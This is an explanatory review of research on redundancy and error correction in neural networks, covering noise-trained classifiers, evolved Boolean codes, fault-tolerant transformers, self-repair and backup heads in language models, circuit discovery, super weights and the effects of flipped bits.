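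Larger weights don't help against multiplicative noise. Some layers instead learned to produce values in two clusters, one near zero and one far from it. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so information carried only by whether a value is near zero can survive almost any noise of this kind. In one classifier, several layers withstood factors with a standard deviation of 10¹⁰ while accuracy fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

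This extreme tolerance appeared only when the noise was in a single layer. When the noise was in every layer, standard deviations between 0.62 and 0.97 were enough to halve the classifiers' advantage over guessing. Borras and colleagues show that a network can become robust without adding redundant parts, so robustness after noisy training is not by itself evidence of an error-correcting code.

### Networks that evolve codes

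The evidence of error correction is much clearer in small networks that evolve under noise. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity* (2023), McCourt, Fiete and Chuang simulated Boolean networks, in which each node is either 0 or 1. At every time step, a table determines each node's new value from the values of a few other nodes. The networks had to calculate a logical function of two inputs, such as AND, and keep the answer at an output node. Noise flipped each node with about 1% probability at every step.

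The researchers changed the tables and connections at random and kept the networks that made the fewest errors. They ran 150 experiments from random starts and included all of them in the results. Over 80% of the networks had a lower error rate than a single node, and the median rate was almost ten times lower.

Most of the networks had learned a code. A typical network of eight nodes settled into one of two states, one for each answer, and the two states differed in all or nearly all of the nodes. This amounts to storing the answer eight times, with some of the copies inverted. When noise flipped a node, the network returned to the correct state within one or two steps. A modular addition network lacks this active repair because it has no further steps in which to restore a damaged wave.

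Error correction also made the networks easier to improve. Even without noise, most single changes to a network without a code destroyed its ability to calculate AND, while only a small share of changes to a network with a code did so. Networks with a code survived three random changes in a row about as often as the others survived one. Random search could therefore go further from a working solution and find better ones. Noise was still necessary to start this process, because a weak code gave no advantage without it.

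However, noise also favoured smaller networks. When the researchers started from larger random networks that already performed a task, evolution under noise removed many of the nodes. Errors can enter or spread through each extra node or connection, so a copy helps only if it prevents more errors than it introduces.

### Language models trained on faulty arithmetic

The same researchers have since applied the idea to language models in *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (McCourt, Fiete and Chuang, 2026). They simulate a low-energy chip that occasionally makes arithmetic mistakes. To detect them, the chip carries the remainder of each number through the calculation and checks it against the result after every four products. If they disagree, the chip discards the four products and continues.

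This turns wrong values into missing ones, which are easier to handle, as the example with three remainders showed. Detecting an error also takes much less circuitry than correcting it. In a 12-bit design, the extra remainder adds only a few percent to the circuitry, while correction could take more circuitry than the original multiplication. The chip therefore doesn't correct errors, and the language model has to work without the missing products.

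The researchers trained thousands of transformers with between 8 million and 930 million weights, discarding random blocks of products with a probability *p* of up to 20%. They measured each model's useful capacity, which is the size of a fault-free model with the same loss divided by the model's own size. A model of 100 million weights that had the same loss as a fault-free model of 60 million would have a useful capacity of 0.6.

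Useful capacity first fell as the models grew, then rose again beyond a certain size. The fitted curve has the form

ln(useful capacity) = −*c*₀ − *c*₁*x* + *c*₂*x*²

where *x* is the logarithm of the model's size relative to a reference size, and the constants depend on *p*. The squared term produces the recovery, and the researchers report that the upturn is also visible in the data without the fit.

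They see the recovery as a sign that the models learn what coding theorists call good codes. In a good code, the share of parts devoted to redundancy stays fixed as the system grows, whereas simple repetition needs an ever larger share for copies, so useful capacity would fall toward zero. Grid cells in the brain, which help represent an animal's position, are thought to use a good code. Each group of these cells records the position only relative to its own repeating interval, like the remainder after division, and groups with different intervals together identify the place.

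The evidence for codes in the language models is indirect, because McCourt and colleagues measured the models' performance and did not look for codewords in their internal signals. Wider layers would reduce the effect of missing products even without a code. Sager and colleagues' formula for deleted contributions gives an error of about 2.9% in a sum of 512 equal products when 10% of the blocks are lost, and 2.1% in a sum of 1,024. The larger models also had more layers in which errors could accumulate, so width may explain only part of the recovery.

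It is also uncertain whether the trend continues in larger models. The researchers conjecture that if faults are rare enough, useful capacity stays above some fixed level for models of any size. Their fitted curve can't hold indefinitely, because at some size it would make faulty models better than perfect ones. And if faults even slightly raise the lowest loss a model can reach, useful capacity would eventually fall to zero as models grow. The models in the study were too small to measure whether faults raise that loss. The researchers estimate that testing the conjecture with about 100 billion weights would take around 100 million GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for the whole study.

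The need for noise in training is better established. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly when the researchers introduced faults afterwards, and at high fault rates those trained on more text could do worse than those trained on less. Models trained with faults lost almost no capacity until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training. This protection requires extra training data, and the amount grows with *p*. The normalization steps and the final output layer never had faults, so the experiments don't show that training with faults can protect every part of a model.

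### Does learning favour programs that correct errors?

Error correction might also appear without noise if the learning process itself favors it. *Simple versus Short*, an essay on singular learning theory, argues that Bayesian learning does. It gives more weight to solutions with a low learning coefficient, the measure introduced earlier of how precisely a solution's parameters have to be set. The essay's argument is about computer programs rather than networks.

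Suppose a machine reads a program and misreads one of its symbols with a small probability ε each time. If one misreading can spoil the output, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to ε, and the loss used in the theory is proportional to ε². If the program can correct one misreading, so that it takes two to spoil the output, the loss is proportional to ε⁴. To keep the loss below 10⁻⁸, ε must be below about 0.0001 in the first case but only below about 0.01 in the second. A random choice of ε is therefore about 100 times more likely to be small enough for the program that corrects errors.

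In terms of the learning coefficient, an unprotected symbol adds up to 1/2, while one that can withstand *C* misreadings adds at most

1 / (2(*C* + 1))

Bayesian learning can therefore favor a program that corrects errors over an equally accurate program of the same length that doesn't. It can favor the error-correcting program even when that program is longer, because ten unprotected symbols can add as much as 5 to the coefficient, while fifteen symbols that withstand one misreading add at most 3.75.

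Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, prove a version of this limit for a chosen set of errors. They have to restrict the set because no program can correct an error in its last step. For the same reason, running a calculation several times and taking a majority vote helps only if the vote itself is reliable.

Their worked example is a small program that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. They examine 30 possible changes to its instructions, for inputs of one or two letters and two steps of computation. Of these, 24 can't affect the output on their own, so for this set the limit on the coefficient is 6 instead of 12. But many of the 24 are changes to instructions that the program uses on these inputs only if another error occurs first. Idle instructions can lower the coefficient just as redundant ones can, so a low coefficient doesn't show that a program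 corrects errors.

These programs also differ greatly from trained networks. The simulated machine can misread a symbol once and read it correctly the next time, so repeating a calculation with the same instructions can help. But a damaged weight is wrong every time the network uses it, so only a separate copy can make up for it. In the modular addition networks described earlier, the learning coefficient hardly changed with the number of frequency groups. This suggests that extra groups carry little or no penalty, but not that learning favors them.

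Neural networks also learn by following gradients, not by Bayesian inference. *Simple versus Short* acknowledges that nobody knows whether their training favours error correction. It cites backup heads as a possible example of error correction. These are components of language models that take over when another component stops working.

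## Do large language models hold spare copies of their computations?

Language models often keep giving the right answer after researchers delete the components that contributed most to it. The remaining components change their output to make up for part of the loss, but experiments have found little evidence that models hold a complete spare copy of the computation.

### Attention heads and the shared stream

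A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it. A layer consists of attention heads and neurons like those in the modular addition networks. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, uses these weights to average information from those tokens' streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream.

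After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed set of weights to get the logits. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much each head adds directly to any logit. The frequency groups in a modular addition network add to the logits in much the same way. But deleting a group from a modular addition network with a single layer of neurons leaves the other groups' waves unchanged, while deleting a component of a language model can change the output of later components, because they take what earlier ones have added as input.

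### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to". The right next word is Mary, so the margin in this task is Mary's logit minus John's. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name into the stream at the end of the sentence.

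*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that deleting all three name mover heads changes the margin by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, make up for most of the loss. Deleting the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they deleted a whole attention layer, another compensated in a similar way, although most deletions affected only a few later layers. This surprised them because the models were trained without dropout, which would favour networks with backups.

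McGrath and colleagues also found that late layers of neurons lower the logit of the most likely token. *Copy Suppression* (2023) shows how such components can cause this compensation, usually called self-repair. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of a name that earlier components already favour. Removing the name movers leaves these heads less to suppress, so they subtract less from Mary's logit. The two heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task, and the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

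Self-repair also occurs on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested every attention head in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens, and examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. When many of the heads in later layers were deleted, other components partly made up for the loss, but the logits still changed by a small but noticeable amount. Part of the repair came from the final rescaling, which enlarges everything left in the stream if a deletion makes the stream smaller.

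### Copies, backups and counterweights

A spare component can contribute all the time, or only after something else fails. Components that merely lower the right answer's score can also cause self-repair. Suppose that a main component adds 3 to the margin, and consider three possible partners for it:

| Partner | Its contribution before and after the main component's deletion | Margin before and after | Apparent self-repair |
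|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copy | 3 and 3 | 6 and 3 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 3 |
| Counterweight | −1 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 1 |

The last column measures self-repair as the main component's contribution of 3 minus the fall in the margin. It is zero for a standing copy, even though the copy keeps the answer right, and positive for the counterweight, which holds no copy of the answer. We therefore can't use studies of self-repair to count a model's standing copies.

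Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups are usually counterweights. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' signal by degrees instead of deleting the neurons, and described the change by a dose λ, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is reversed.

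A backup that switches on after damage should contribute nothing at first and then rise sharply at some dose. Most of the later components they tested instead followed a straight line:

contribution to the margin = *c* + γ · λ

Here *c* is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the doses halfway between them, depending on the model. The researchers also applied the method to the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes.

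This is good evidence that the response is gradual and comes from fixed connections, but a straight line doesn't rule out a backup. If *c* is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. Someone who measured contributions only before and after a deletion would think the component had been dormant. The number of counterweights also depends on which components were studied. The researchers chose these 81 because their output weights raise or lower the logits of words about truth and falsity.

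### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each kind of response contributes. They use the name task and divide the effect of a deletion into four parts:

fall in margin = direct contribution removed − reduction in suppression − net response of other components − effect of the final rescaling

In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, the ten heads that contributed most to the right name were deleted. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. Reduced suppression by the counterweights accounted for 0.32, about a third of the repair. Other heads and neurons accounted for 0.51, and the final rescaling for 0.14.

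They then compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data. Because the contribution of the top ten heads varies between models, they adjusted the deletions to remove a similar amount from each. They also repeated the test while holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the deletions.

| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with these responses blocked |
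|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, so their margins grew slightly. The three larger ones made up for only 32% to 46% of it, partly because they have less suppression to reduce. The suppressing heads subtract an amount equal to about 25% of the final margin in the smallest model, but only about 5% in the largest.

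The backups also restore less, though they haven't disappeared. In the largest model, blocking the main backup heads increased the damage by 0.30, yet the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. The response was also spread over more heads, with 34 supplying 90% of the positive response in the largest model, compared with one in the model with 1 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some heads' changes may cancel others', but they have not tested this.

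Rounding the weights of selected heads to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run, gave a similar result. This disturbs many weights slightly instead of removing whole heads. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. When the researchers deleted a random half of all attention heads, repair declined with model size if that half happened to include many important heads, but showed no steady trend for typical halves.

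These experiments cover a single task built from sentence templates. Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend in a second family of models, OPT, but the models are several years old, and those in the main comparison have at most 12 billion parameters. We don't know whether the trend continues in the largest current models.

### Why deleting one component understates its role

A dormant backup looks unimportant. It also makes the main component look unimportant, because deleting that component does little harm when the backup takes over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests how well different methods rank the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small above unrelated heads. The best method that used only the intact model ranked a backup head above an unrelated one in 66.5% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking heads by how much their importance increased when the three name-mover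 heads were removed raised this to 94.1%.

The improvement depended on which heads were missing. When the researchers first deleted three other heads whose removal caused similar damage, their method found the backups in only about 40% of comparisons, so damage in general doesn't expose these backups.

Standing copies can also hide a component's role if researchers record only whether the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models answering questions about pictures that conflict with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer based on that knowledge. In 85.5% of the examples where deleting all 21 changed the prediction, no single deletion changed it. But deleting individual heads still reduced the margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so researchers can detect a head's contribution by measuring the margin even when the answer stays the same. In PaliGemma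 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect, so the amount of sharing varies considerably between models.

### Many circuits for one task

Redundancy also affects automatic methods for finding circuits. One such method, ACDC, tests the connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with one from an altered input, and discards the connection if the output barely changes. If either of two connections can serve the same function, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other. It can also return different circuits for the same model when the inputs differ slightly.

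In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to repeat a token from earlier in the text. For example, after A B C D, some other tokens and A B C again, the model has to predict D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency ranges and a mixed sample, and drew new tokens three times for each.

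In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges. Yet a circuit found with one sample of tokens was almost exactly as accurate on another sample from the same range.

The connections that ACDC found in only one of the five conditions were useful, but not particularly for the tokens that led ACDC to select them. Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition where ACDC had found them and by 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point.

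The deletion results suggest that the model does not contain many spare copies of the circuit. When Makou and colleagues disrupted the connections in any one circuit and left all other connections intact, accuracy fell to at most 0.44%. A typical circuit in the largest model contains only about 3% of the connections. If the other 97% had included an independent copy, the model should still have been able to repeat some of the tokens.

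The alternatives seem to be mostly different routes between shared components. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave only about 12% accuracy. Also keeping every other outgoing connection of the same components raised accuracy to about 97%. The shared core includes most of the heads known to do the copying. Some record, at each token, which token came before it, and others use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

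A circuit found by pruning is therefore a sufficient set of connections, but it may not be the only one. In an earlier study, Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit in tiny networks trained on logical functions and found many that made no errors. Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

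### A redundant step in a sparse model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models in which this kind of redundancy should be rare. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they forced most of the weights to be zero while the models learned to predict Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This constraint makes a model less likely to use unnecessary neurons, and the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

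In one task, the model must predict whether a list in the code ends with one closing bracket or two. An attention head in layer 2 detects opening brackets and averages the result over the preceding text. It writes this average to channel 1249 of the residual stream, which represents how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 then compares this value with a threshold and, if the list is nested, raises the logit for two brackets.

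Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, and its contribution closely follows layer 2's. One head in layer 3 does essentially the same calculation as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. To simplify the circuit, Gao and colleagues removed layer 3 and enlarged layer 2's output to compensate.

They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition, in which a model stores several features in overlapping patterns of the same numbers. If layer 3 also carried some other feature, enlarging layer 2's output would restore the nesting depth but lose that feature. A test using only bracket problems would not reveal the loss.

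They therefore tested the model on its ordinary training text. Setting layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 to zero raised the loss by 0.004 per token. Replacing that contribution with a fixed linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. So layer 2 can supply about 80% of what layer 3 adds to this channel. They concluded that the redundancy was probably harmless.

But layer 3 is not necessarily a spare copy of layer 2. If layer 2 failed, the head that copies its result would fail too, and only the head that repeats the calculation could take over. Gao and colleagues suspect that layer 3 mainly amplifies the signal. Deleting layer 2 instead, and measuring how well the model still tells one bracket from two, would show whether layer 3 can replace it. The paper's other deletion results give little sign of complete copies elsewhere, since removing a circuit's few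 components and keeping the rest of the network severely reduced performance on that circuit's task.

### Redundant layers

In a network with a residual stream, a signal can pass through a layer or go around it. Three layers give eight paths, and four of them remain if one layer is missing. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites the view that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower paths, which would explain why removing one layer often does little harm. The paper's own experiments compared deletions in an image model with meaningless disturbances of the same size. How much the network compensated depended on what the deleted part had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

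A model that can safely lose one layer may not be able to lose several. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, took SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers, and replaced the weights of individual layers, one at a time, with the average of the neighbouring layers' weights. The intact model had a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) of 22.6. Replacing layer 19 raised it by 2.6%, while replacing layer 11 raised it by more than 63,000%.

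The study then scaled down the weights in all nine layers together that it had labelled redundant. Multiplying them by 0.9 raised perplexity to 26.95, but multiplying them by 0.7 raised it to 928. In an idealized modular addition network, by contrast, the right answer still scores highest when a whole group's output shrinks to a tenth. The 0.7 and the tenth aren't directly comparable, because a neuron's output in SmolLM2 depends on a product of three weights. Multiplying all three by 0.7 shrinks the output to roughly a third.

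A flaw in the labelling also weakens the result. The nine layers include the first and the last, which have a neighbour on only one side. The reported change in perplexity for these two was exactly zero, which suggests that the replacement test never altered them. When Wietrzykowski later added noise to the last layer, perplexity rose to 1,289, so that layer was not redundant. The collapse may therefore come from damage to essential layers. The study also measured perplexity on only ten sentences, so small differences between layers are unreliable.

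### Random noise in every weight

Two studies from 2026 came closer to the noise tests on modular addition by adding random noise to all the weights of a language model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) generated up to 5,000 noisy variants of a model and tested each on 200 examples of a task. They kept the best 50 and had them vote on new questions. The vote was often much more accurate than the original model. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, voting raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%.

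Gan and Isola concluded that the weights of large trained models are surrounded by a dense "thicket" of variants, each better than the original at some task. They also reported that the share of variants that improve on the original grows with model size.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they don't require noise in every weight. On Countdown, disturbing a single component of the first layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct produced at least 85% of the gain. They then left the weights unchanged and gave each variant its own random shift for the logit of every token in the vocabulary, keeping those shifts the same for all questions. They also tested ordinary random sampling, in which the original model answers many times, choosing each token at random according to its probability.

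| Task | Original model | Noise in all weights, then voting | Random sampling, then voting | Random logit shifts, then voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 89.4% | 91.9% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% | 52.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 74.4% | 73.2% |

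Voting helps when the variants tend to agree on the right answer and make different mistakes. The frequency groups have a similar advantage because they all favour the right answer but rank the wrong ones differently. But each vote comes from a run of the whole network, so the success of voting is not evidence about groups inside the network.

Selection matters too, especially for weaker models. In those models, random sampling, which has no lasting variants to select from, did much worse on some tasks than voting among selected variants. Averaging the selected variants' weights into one network produced almost no gain, with 68.4% on Countdown and 62.0% on MATH-500. We would expect this if most of the noise is unrelated to the task, because the average of 50 independent changes is about a seventh the size of a single change, which leaves the network close to the original.

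The experiments do show that many networks with weights close to the trained ones still work and give answers that differ in useful ways. Dufour and colleagues explain that a small change in the weights mainly shifts the logits, so random logit shifts can have a similar effect. They don't rule out useful structure near the trained weights, but the gains from voting are not evidence of it.

The gains also don't measure how well a model withstands noise. With 5,000 variants, the vote uses only the best 1%, so a typical variant could be worse than the original. The noise was also additive, with the same standard deviation for every weight, so the results provide little evidence about multiplicative noise. To test robustness, researchers would need to report the accuracy of unselected variants as the noise increases.

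### Do language models add up parallel groups?

The closest match to the summed frequency groups comes from a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Each token's logit is the sum of three paths, one directly from the current token, one through attention and one through the neurons. The highest-scoring tokens on these paths are " Mrs", "ely" and "ATION", but all three paths give "E" a fairly high score, so its total is the highest.

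As in modular addition, the highest-scoring wrong answers differ from path to path, so adding the scores separates the right answer from them. But in modular addition, each complete frequency group already gives the right answer its highest score, so one group is enough for accuracy. Here, every path on its own would give a wrong token the highest score. Each path contributes only part of the evidence, so this example gives no reason to call any of them a spare.

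The more plausible examples of standing copies come from larger models. Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B by Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues, in which several pathways wrote the answer to the residual stream at the same time. One took it from the question, another from worked examples, and another from the reasoning the model had already written. Similarly, each of the 21 heads in Qwen-VL adds to the margin while the model is intact.

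These cases support the view that components add to the same logits in parallel, but they don't show that the components are independent. Pathways that read different parts of a text may still rely on the same earlier layers, and an error there would affect all of them. A modular addition network with one layer of neurons can't self-repair, because self-repair requires later components to respond to changes in earlier ones.

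Modular addition can also be analyzed more exactly. The frequencies and heights of the waves determine the margin by which each group favors the right answer over each wrong answer, so we can calculate which groups an idealized network could lose. Researchers have no comparable formula for the heads of a language model. To find out how many heads a model can lose, they have to delete them in combination and measure the margin each time.

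## Why can a network survive noise everywhere and fail when a few weights change?

Independent random errors in many weights push an answer's score both up and down, so most of their effect cancels. The errors don't cancel if they all push the score the same way, or if one is very large and hits a weight that the rest of the network depends on. Some language models contain such weights, and setting just one to zero can leave a model with 7 billion weights unable to write a sentence.

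### A hundred contributions

Suppose 100 neurons each add 1 to the right answer's score, and each contribution has an independent random error of 20%. The typical error of the total is 0.2 × √100 = 2, or 2%. If all 100 contributions instead shrink by 20%, the total falls by 20%.

What matters for the answer is whether the errors also line up across rival answers. Suppose a wrong answer gets 100 contributions of 0.8:

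| Damage | Right answer | Wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| independent errors of 20% | 100 ± 2 | 80 ± 1.6 | 20 ± 2.6 |
| one contribution to the right answer lost | 99 | 80 | 19 |
| all contributions shrink by 20% | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| right answer's shrink by 20%, wrong answer's grow by 20% | 80 | 96 | −16 |

Independent errors would have to reach almost eight times their typical size to produce the wrong answer, while aligned errors of the same 20% are easily enough.

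*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati et al., 2026) derives the same contrast for errors in computer memory. With *n* inputs to a neuron, the squared error grows like *n* if the errors are independent and like *n*² if they share a direction. If the signal grows like *n*, as the paper assumes, aligned errors remain the same percentage of it at any width, so extra neurons neither protect against them nor make them worse. The paper instead concludes that aligned errors hurt wide layers disproportionately, but it compares a squared error with an unsquared signal.

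Errors also fail to cancel when the contributions are very unequal. If one neuron contributes 50 and fifty others contribute 1 each, independent errors of 20% shift the total by about 10%, which the network may well survive, but deleting the large contribution removes half the total.

### One weight among billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of this inequality. They call a weight a super weight if removing it destroys the model's ability to generate text. Most of the models they examined have between one and three, and none has more than six. Llama-7B has one:

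| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model, set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Guessing would give an average accuracy of about 30%. Some of the 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't explain its importance.

Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a smoothed version of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. A matrix called the down-projection then maps the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. The super weights are in this matrix, mostly in early layers.

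Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the process in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. In Llama-3.2-1B, one input to an early layer has a value of 8.8 at the first token, while all the others are below 2. Both of a neuron's sums grow in proportion to this input, so its output grows with the square of the input. The weights leaving one neuron then turn this output into values as large as 400, called massive activations, in a few channels of the residual stream. They appear abruptly in a single layer, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), and persist because later layers add to the stream instead of replacing it.

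Massive activations seem to let attention heads have no effect when no token is relevant. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even then. It usually attends to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that rescaling turns tokens with massive activations into nearly constant inputs, which allows sinks to form.

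Losing the massive activation can't explain all of the damage from removing the super weight. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. They also found that attention sinks persisted without the super weight, but predictions shifted toward common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top choice is "the", at 9.0%.

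### How common are super weights?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had published. In Mistral-7B, one weight was again enough to cause it. In five other models without published locations, they set the two largest weights to zero instead, which had no measurable effect. They concluded that super weights are not universal.

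At least one of those five models, Llama-3.2-1B, does have them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) searched it for weights that produce massive activations and found four. Removing them made the model's output repetitive and uninformative. All four carry the output of a single neuron, the one Mao and colleagues identified. The massive activation therefore occupies several channels, but these are not independent copies, because they all fail if that neuron does.

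Mixture-of-experts models can also fail when a few weights are removed, even though they divide a layer's neurons into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token. When Su and colleagues removed ten particular experts from the 15,677 in DeepSeek-R1, its average score on five reasoning tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8. Removing ten random experts left it at 75.5. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing three weights, each in a different expert, ruined the output.

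The evidence for individual weights is more mixed. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested candidate super weights in four mixture-of-experts models, and only the Qwen3 model stopped producing coherent text. Wesel suspects that the other models were trained to spread work more evenly over their experts, but did not test this.

The known super weights may not be the only critical ones. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) rank weights by combining their values with their gradients. Changing fewer than one weight in 2 million sharply reduced performance.

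You can't tell from a model's design which channels will hold the largest values. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of the same model trained from different random starts. The three largest channels at the attention sink were different in every version. As training continued, the large values became concentrated in fewer channels.

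### Why modest noise misses them

Multiplicative noise on every weight also changes the super weights, but too little to make the network fail. In the noise test by McCracken and colleagues, 95% of the random factors lay between 0.64 and 1.55. A factor of 0.1 would have been ten standard deviations from the centre, and a factor of zero was impossible.

Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3. The collapse occurred at zero, while moderate amplification slightly improved accuracy, from 70.1% to 70.5% in Llama-7B. One likely reason is that each layer rescales the residual stream before using it. McClendon and colleagues point out that a layer's output then depends much more on the stream's direction than on its size, so a value that is already huge can grow further with little effect. But setting the super weight in Llama-7B to zero still leaves the massive activation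 at a quarter of its normal value, so the model must start to fail somewhere above that level.

Random deletion has the opposite weakness because it changes a weight enough to cause a collapse but is very unlikely to select a super weight. Deleting 1,000 random weights from a model with 7 billion would include a particular super weight in about one test in 7 million.

### What a flipped bit does to a weight

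Radiation, ageing and low voltage can flip a bit in a computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. The damage depends on which bit it is. The common 16-bit format float16 uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

weight = ± (1 + fraction) · 2^(exponent − 15)

The five exponent bits count for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Flipping one of them therefore multiplies or divides the weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or 65,536. For a weight of 0.02, the result is:

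| Flipped bit | New weight | Change | Size of the change in standard deviations of the laboratory noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest fraction bit | 0.028 | × 1.39 | 1.5 |
| exponent bit 1 | 0.01 | ÷ 2 | 3.1 |
| exponent bit 2 | 0.08 | × 4 | 6.2 |
| exponent bit 4 | 0.32 | × 16 | 12 |
| exponent bit 8 | 0.00008 | ÷ 256 | 25 |
| exponent bit 16 | 1,311 | × 65,536 | 49 |
| sign | −0.02 | × −1 | impossible |

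The last column uses the noise of McCracken and colleagues, which multiplies weights by factors *e*^*s*, with σ = 0.225. The most damaging flip is 49 standard deviations away, so no realistic number of noise tests would include a change that large. In the 32-bit format, flipping the largest exponent bit changes a weight by a factor of 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

### Number format, sparsity and depth

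Bacellar and colleagues calculate the average squared error of a neuron's output when every stored bit flips independently with the same small probability. Whole numbers are safer than floating-point numbers because a flip adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which is at most 128 steps in an 8-bit whole number.

Compressed models often store weights as whole numbers and multiply all the weights in a layer by one shared scale. A flipped bit in the scale changes every weight in the layer, so this format has its own rare but severe failure. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit scale and an 8-bit offset, about one random bit flip in 200,000 hits the scale or the offset.

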